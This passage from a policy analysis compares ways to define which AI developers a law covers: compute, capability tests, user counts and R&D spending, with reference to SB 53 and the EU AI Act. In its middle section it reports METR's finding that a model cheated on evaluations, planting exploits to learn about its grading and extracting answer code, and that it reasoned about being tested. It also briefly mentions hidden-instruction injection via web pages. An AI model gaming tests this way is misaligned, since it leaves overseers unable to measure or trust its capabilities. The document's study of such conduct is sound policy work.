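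A four-month lag is also hard to reconcile with the yearly reductions in compute described above. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, four months of progress reduces it by a factor of 1.8. If it falls twentyfold, the factor is 2.7. Yet open models often seem to use around a tenth of the compute of the leading closed models. Distillation from those closed models and tuning to benchmarks would each explain part of the difference. The closed models may also be smaller than people assume.

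Compact models that run on a personal computer are not far behind the most capable ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that any ability appearing at the frontier is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Epoch AI says this complicates the options for regulators. The finding concerns ability in general and does not show that a laptop model can do serious harm.

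### Dangerous abilities below the threshold

The best 2026 evidence on dangerous abilities comes from cyberattack tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organizations' data to estimate a similar gap in general ability, of four to eight months.

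The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), broadly agrees. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Both models probably used fewer than 10^26 operations, though Epoch AI's table has no estimate for either. The latest models from the same two companies that do have estimates are GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, at a little over 4 × 10^24 each. To exceed the threshold, the companies would have had to increase training compute more than twentyfold in well under a year. CAISI also reports that Z.ai, the maker of GLM, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so even if a GLM model exceeded the threshold, Z.ai would have only SB 53's basic duties.

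*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, puts GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the attacks in a set of long, multi-step ones. It often finished the early stages, such as scouting the target, but then failed to carry its progress through the rest.

Benchmarks of general ability can mislead here. In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leading American ones on key benchmarks.

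But Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models when the British and American institutes jointly tested it on writing working exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did beat GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The article suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which would fit Epoch AI's warning that distilled models can look better on popular benchmarks than they are elsewhere.

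An open model can also do more harm than a closed one of equal ability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards because nobody controls access. AISI warned that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

This evidence supports Newsom's prediction about smaller models if "smaller" means trained with less compute. By mid-2026, models that were probably well under the threshold could attack computers about as well as the best closed models of the previous winter. The evidence does not show that models small enough to run on a laptop can do this, and it covers cyberattacks, not biological weapons.

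### The defenders' reply

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this but reply that the newest abilities still appear first in the largest training runs, so a fixed threshold covers the first models to have an ability even when it misses later ones. A regulator who sees an ability when it first appears can warn others to expect it in more models.

AISI's results support the reply, since the most capable models in its cyber tests have always been closed. Epoch AI also concluded in April 2026 that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A poorer company can copy published methods and distill from rivals' models, but richer ones can copy too, and a company that copies has to wait for its rivals to finish. Epoch AI doubted that copying and distillation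 could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It called the future of that difference an open question, but thought the American lead over China was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of quickly expanding Chinese chip production. It also quoted Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

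Comparisons of individual models are worse for defenders of compute thresholds. Grok 4 did not beat GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and regarded this as a disaster.

The reply therefore holds better for companies than for models. Most of a company's compute goes to experiments, which aren't counted in the compute for a single training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. SB 53 works partly at the company level, because one run above 10^26 operations brings a company under the law. But the framework and release reports it then requires from large companies cover only frontier models, so a company's best model can still fall outside them.

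Nobody outside the companies can test whether training compute still separates the most capable of the newest models from the rest. The developers of the closed models released in 2026 have not published their training compute, and Epoch AI's table has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute at GPT-5 to be temporary, because developers would soon scale up the later stages of training to the point where further gains required more total compute. It predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. If it was right about GPT-6 and similar models, the best models again come from the largest training runs, and the threshold now catches the first models to reach a new level of capability more reliably than it would have in 2025.

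The risk summary that a large frontier developer publishes with a new frontier model could warn hospitals, utilities and software makers about a new ability, but only four to seven months before an open model offers the same ability. Anyone can then download the open model, and its developer may not have to report to California.

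## Whether capability tests, user numbers or company size could do better than compute

Compute has become a less reliable guide to which models are the most capable. A replacement would have to track danger better, and it would also have to let companies tell whether the law applies to them and let others check their answer. Capability tests measure danger most directly, but in 2026 their results were still too unstable to determine on their own which developers a law covers. User numbers are available only after a model is released, and a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do.

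### Writing a test into a law

A capability threshold sets a level of performance on a dangerous task. A statute using one would have to name a set of tasks and a passing score, because a phrase like "models that can help attack computers" would be too vague to test. It would also have to specify which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, whether its safeguards are on, and who runs the test, since changing any of these conditions could change the score. A workable clause might cover any model that completes half of a named set of software exploits, with its safeguards off, when an approved outside evaluator tests it before release.

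Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observes that OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, not by the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer can also act without a clear test result, as Anthropic did when it added safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has adopted a policy close to what Newsom asked for. It gives each future advanced model one of three levels for each of four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model that trails its rivals overall can therefore face strict conditions because of one ability. DeepSeek also plans to test any model it might offer for download with the protections of its online service switched off, since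 people who run their own copy can run it without them.

A company can apply a rough standard to itself and act on a suspicion, but a legal threshold must be enforceable even when the developer disputes the result.

### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had trouble getting a usable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time people need, that a model completes on half its attempts. METR estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

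GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating attempts. The last column of the table applies an invented legal threshold of 40 hours, a normal working week.

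| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval | Above 40 hours? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | — | Yes |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. By comparison, choosing between five and eight operations per parameter per token changes a compute estimate by a factor of 1.6, and the developer knows which figure is right.

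METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Its longest tasks take about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range they can measure. A law that named this test would have needed a new test by 2026, and legislators would also have had to anticipate the question of cheating.

METR's usual rule suits tests of how much work a model can do without cheating. It suits a law about cyberattacks less well, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of the ability the law is meant to detect. A regulator would therefore need different scoring rules for different dangers.

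Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently once it recognizes a test, a low score doesn't prove it lacks the ability. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

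METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Experts could therefore judge a model they could not reliably score, which is an argument for letting a regulator weigh evidence instead of relying on a number.

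That judgment depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and said it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. A law based on test results would have to give evaluators a right of access and a right to publish.

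GPT-5.6 Sol may be close to a worst case for measurement, because long, open-ended tasks give a model many chances to cheat. A written virology exam would probably produce a more consistent score, but it would reveal less about what someone could do with the model in a laboratory.

### A duty to test instead of a trigger

A trigger based on test results also gives developers a reason not to test for dangerous properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers would have "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing such properties if finding one brought them under the law. The public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

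SB 53 avoids part of this problem because compute and revenue, rather than test results, determine which companies count as large frontier developers. Those developers must publish their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and test their models against them, and they cannot avoid coverage by skipping a test.

The weakness is that the developer chooses the thresholds. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that all three top companies have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, so it has an interest in reading their record this way. But it also argues that a legal duty to follow a framework is only as demanding as the framework, and that point doesn't depend on the companies' record.

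SB 53 also weakens the objection that test-based triggers can't work because a model can't be tested before it is trained. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, but most of SB 53's reporting duties for a new model are due at or before its release, when the developer can already test the finished model.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal AI testing center, define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to their risks and update that definition over time. It cites the EU's AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A relative standard doesn't go out of date, but it can stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, even if it had fallen far behind the most advanced models.

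### Counting users

User numbers are a suitable measure for harms that grow as more people depend on a system. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. An attacker who planted hidden instructions in web pages that the system reads could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no dangerous abilities. A count of the system's users would reveal that risk, but the number of operations used to train it and its score on a weapons test would not.

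SB 1047 and SB 53 mainly address harms that one user could cause by misusing a model, such as a biological or chemical attack, and that user might be among the first hundred. A duty to assess a model before release comes too late if it applies only once the model reaches a user threshold, such as the 10,000 registered business users in the EU's criteria.

User counts are unreliable for open models, because a single download of Evo 2 might serve thousands of people or nobody. A company that runs a model on its own computers can count its user accounts, so a user threshold would work better for models whose developers already have the most control over misuse.

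A law can apply based on the kind of use instead of the number of users, as New York City's does for hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

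Bommasani and colleagues' warning about self-assessment is based on a New York rule under which each employer decided for itself whether the rule covered its software. Their source is *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues. Few employers visibly complied, but that doesn't show how many of the others were required to.

SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a developer that estimates its own compute at below 10^26 operations files nothing. The weakness is less serious here because a count of operations leaves less room for interpretation than the question of whether software makes a hiring decision, and because only a handful of companies come near the threshold, so outsiders can watch them. Lawmakers could require any developer that claims an exemption for a large training run to file a short statement of its reasons. The regulator could then check the claim, and a false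 one could carry a penalty.

A broad definition of use creates the opposite problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, credit, housing or other services. They argue that posting a job advertisement on social media might have triggered these requirements, because an algorithm influences who sees it. Their example is a small business, although they say the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses. The argument applies just as well to a company with a thousand employees.

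### The EU's power to designate a model

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with a regulator's judgment. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, even without an alert from the scientific panel. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), only one of the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII concerns compute. The Commission has also written, in guidance it calls preliminary, that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

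The Commission's designation power may even reach specialized models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about a tenth of the compute in the EU's threshold. The designation criteria mention biological sequences as a kind of data, which suggests that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. But the power covers only general-purpose models, so the argument works only if a protein model counts as one. SB 53's definition of a foundation model raises the same difficulty, and SB 53 has no designation power.

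Under the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a designated company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission can also update the criteria without a new act of the European Parliament.

The Commission does not appear to have announced designating any model below the compute threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. Before that, it relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the scientific panel of 60 experts had held its first meeting by the end of July.

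The European Commission first formally used its new powers on August 29, when it sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models, among others. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The AI Office was checking compliance with existing duties, so these requests are not evidence of how well designation works.

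The more immediate problem for the EU's rule is the growing number of models above its threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was becoming outdated even though the Commission can revise it, a power SB 53 does not give California's agencies.

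### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper with the Carnegie Endowment on July 7, 2025, three weeks after the governor's experts advised against generic thresholds based on company size. They propose regulating large frontier AI developers as companies, roughly as American law regulates banks and insurers. They argue that a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, while a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, and that AI developers resemble banks in this respect.

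Part of their case is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a highly capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge is combined with a much weaker model that has it. Dozens of small models working in parallel might match one large model, even if each is far below any compute threshold.

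The other part concerns the word "model". Developers fine-tune, combine and extend existing systems, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define when a model is new. Ball had also argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that future models may keep learning after release, so there may be no finished version to classify. Under a company-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new ability in anything it was training, storing or running. Such a law would have required OpenAI to report on GPT-5 whether or not its training passed 10^26 operations.

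Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This answers two objections that the governor's experts raised to using company size. Because it counts only spending on AI, it would leave out a huge retailer experimenting with chatbots and include a developer with few employees but enormous computing bills. A company can also tell from its spending plans whether it is covered before training begins.

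A spending threshold would also avoid some disputes over compute, because failed training runs and synthetic data cost money whether or not anyone counts them as training a particular model. But a developer uses the same chips and staff for research and for serving customers, so someone would have to divide the cost between the two. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a laboratory can spend billions before it has any.

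Three hypothetical companies show what each trigger would catch. The first is a new lab with no revenue that spends $3 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. The second is a retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spends $100 million on AI. The third is a lab with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending, whose small open model was trained with 5 × 10^24 operations.

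| Company | Revenue over $500 million | AI research over $1 billion | SB 53's fuller duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New laboratory | Missed | Caught | Missed; basic duties only |
| Retailer | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Lean laboratory | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Research spending sorts the first two companies more sensibly than revenue does. None of the rules covers the third, which resembles the experts' DeepSeek example. Lowering the spending threshold to $250 million would cover it, along with other companies far from the frontier.

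Revenue still suits the one purpose that Bommasani and colleagues allowed it, sparing start-ups, and SB 53 uses it that way.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion than about under-inclusion. A developer could split its research budget among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for many purposes, and so few companies work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, however, they say a law on the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for the remaining models. They also leave narrow systems out of their proposal, so it addresses neither kind of small model that Newsom's letter might have meant.

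According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers. Its founders would still need a rule for deciding who is a frontier developer.

### Joining two tests with "and" or "or"

A law can combine any of these measures with compute. If developers must meet both conditions, the law covers fewer cases than either condition would alone, and it covers more if meeting one is enough.

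Suppose two tests each miss 30 percent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If a law covers only models that both tests flag, a dangerous model has a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, chance of being covered. If the law covers models that either test flags, the chance is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 percent.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered, of 10 | Harmless models covered, of 990 |
| --- | --- | --- |
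| One test alone | 7 | 99 |
| Both tests required | About 5 | About 10 |
| Either test enough | About 9 | About 188 |

Requiring both tests removes nine-tenths of the needless burden but misses two additional dangerous models. Accepting either test catches two more and nearly doubles the burden. The differences would usually be smaller with real measures, which overlap because companies that train the largest models also tend to have the most money.

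SB 1047 covered models that met both a compute and a cost threshold, and SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold. The design that defenders of compute thresholds prefer, a compute filter followed by a capability test, also requires two conditions if only models that fail the test carry the full duties. The test can then exempt harmless models above the compute threshold, but it can't bring in dangerous models below it.

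The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it meets "any" of the conditions in Article 51, so a small model can qualify if the Commission designates it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues for a stricter reading, in which a model must also present systemic risk as the Act defines it. On that reading, the Commission would need more than impressive test scores to designate a compact chatbot.

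Requiring a second condition can answer only Newsom's complaint about the burden on harmless large models, and offering an alternative condition can answer only his complaint about missing dangerous small ones. A rule that answered both would need this form:

covered = (above the compute threshold **and** shown to have a dangerous ability) **or** designated individually

| Rule | Harmless large model | Dangerous compact chatbot | Dangerous protein model |
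| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute and cost (SB 1047) | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Compute and revenue (SB 53's fuller duties) | Covered if the developer earns enough | Missed | Missed |
| Compute, then a capability test | Exempt after testing | Missed | Missed |
| Compute or designation (EU) | Covered | Can be added | Can be added if it counts as general-purpose |
| Compute and a test, or designation in any field | Exempt after testing | Can be added | Can be added |

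The combined rule has the same problems as its parts. Its first half depends on tests like the one that gave GPT-5.6 Sol three different scores. A law could reduce this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer, so that a large model stays covered when its results are unclear. The developer would then have a reason to investigate, which it would lack if only bad results triggered coverage.

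Its second half gives a regulator discretion, and companies need to know how the regulator will use it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Whether or not that is accurate, a law can avoid the problem by setting out its criteria and letting companies ask for reassessment, as the EU does.

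A regulator also has to find the dangerous small models. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission now has channels for complaints and whistleblowers in addition to its scientific panel, and these might help. But designating a model would come too late if people had already downloaded its weights.
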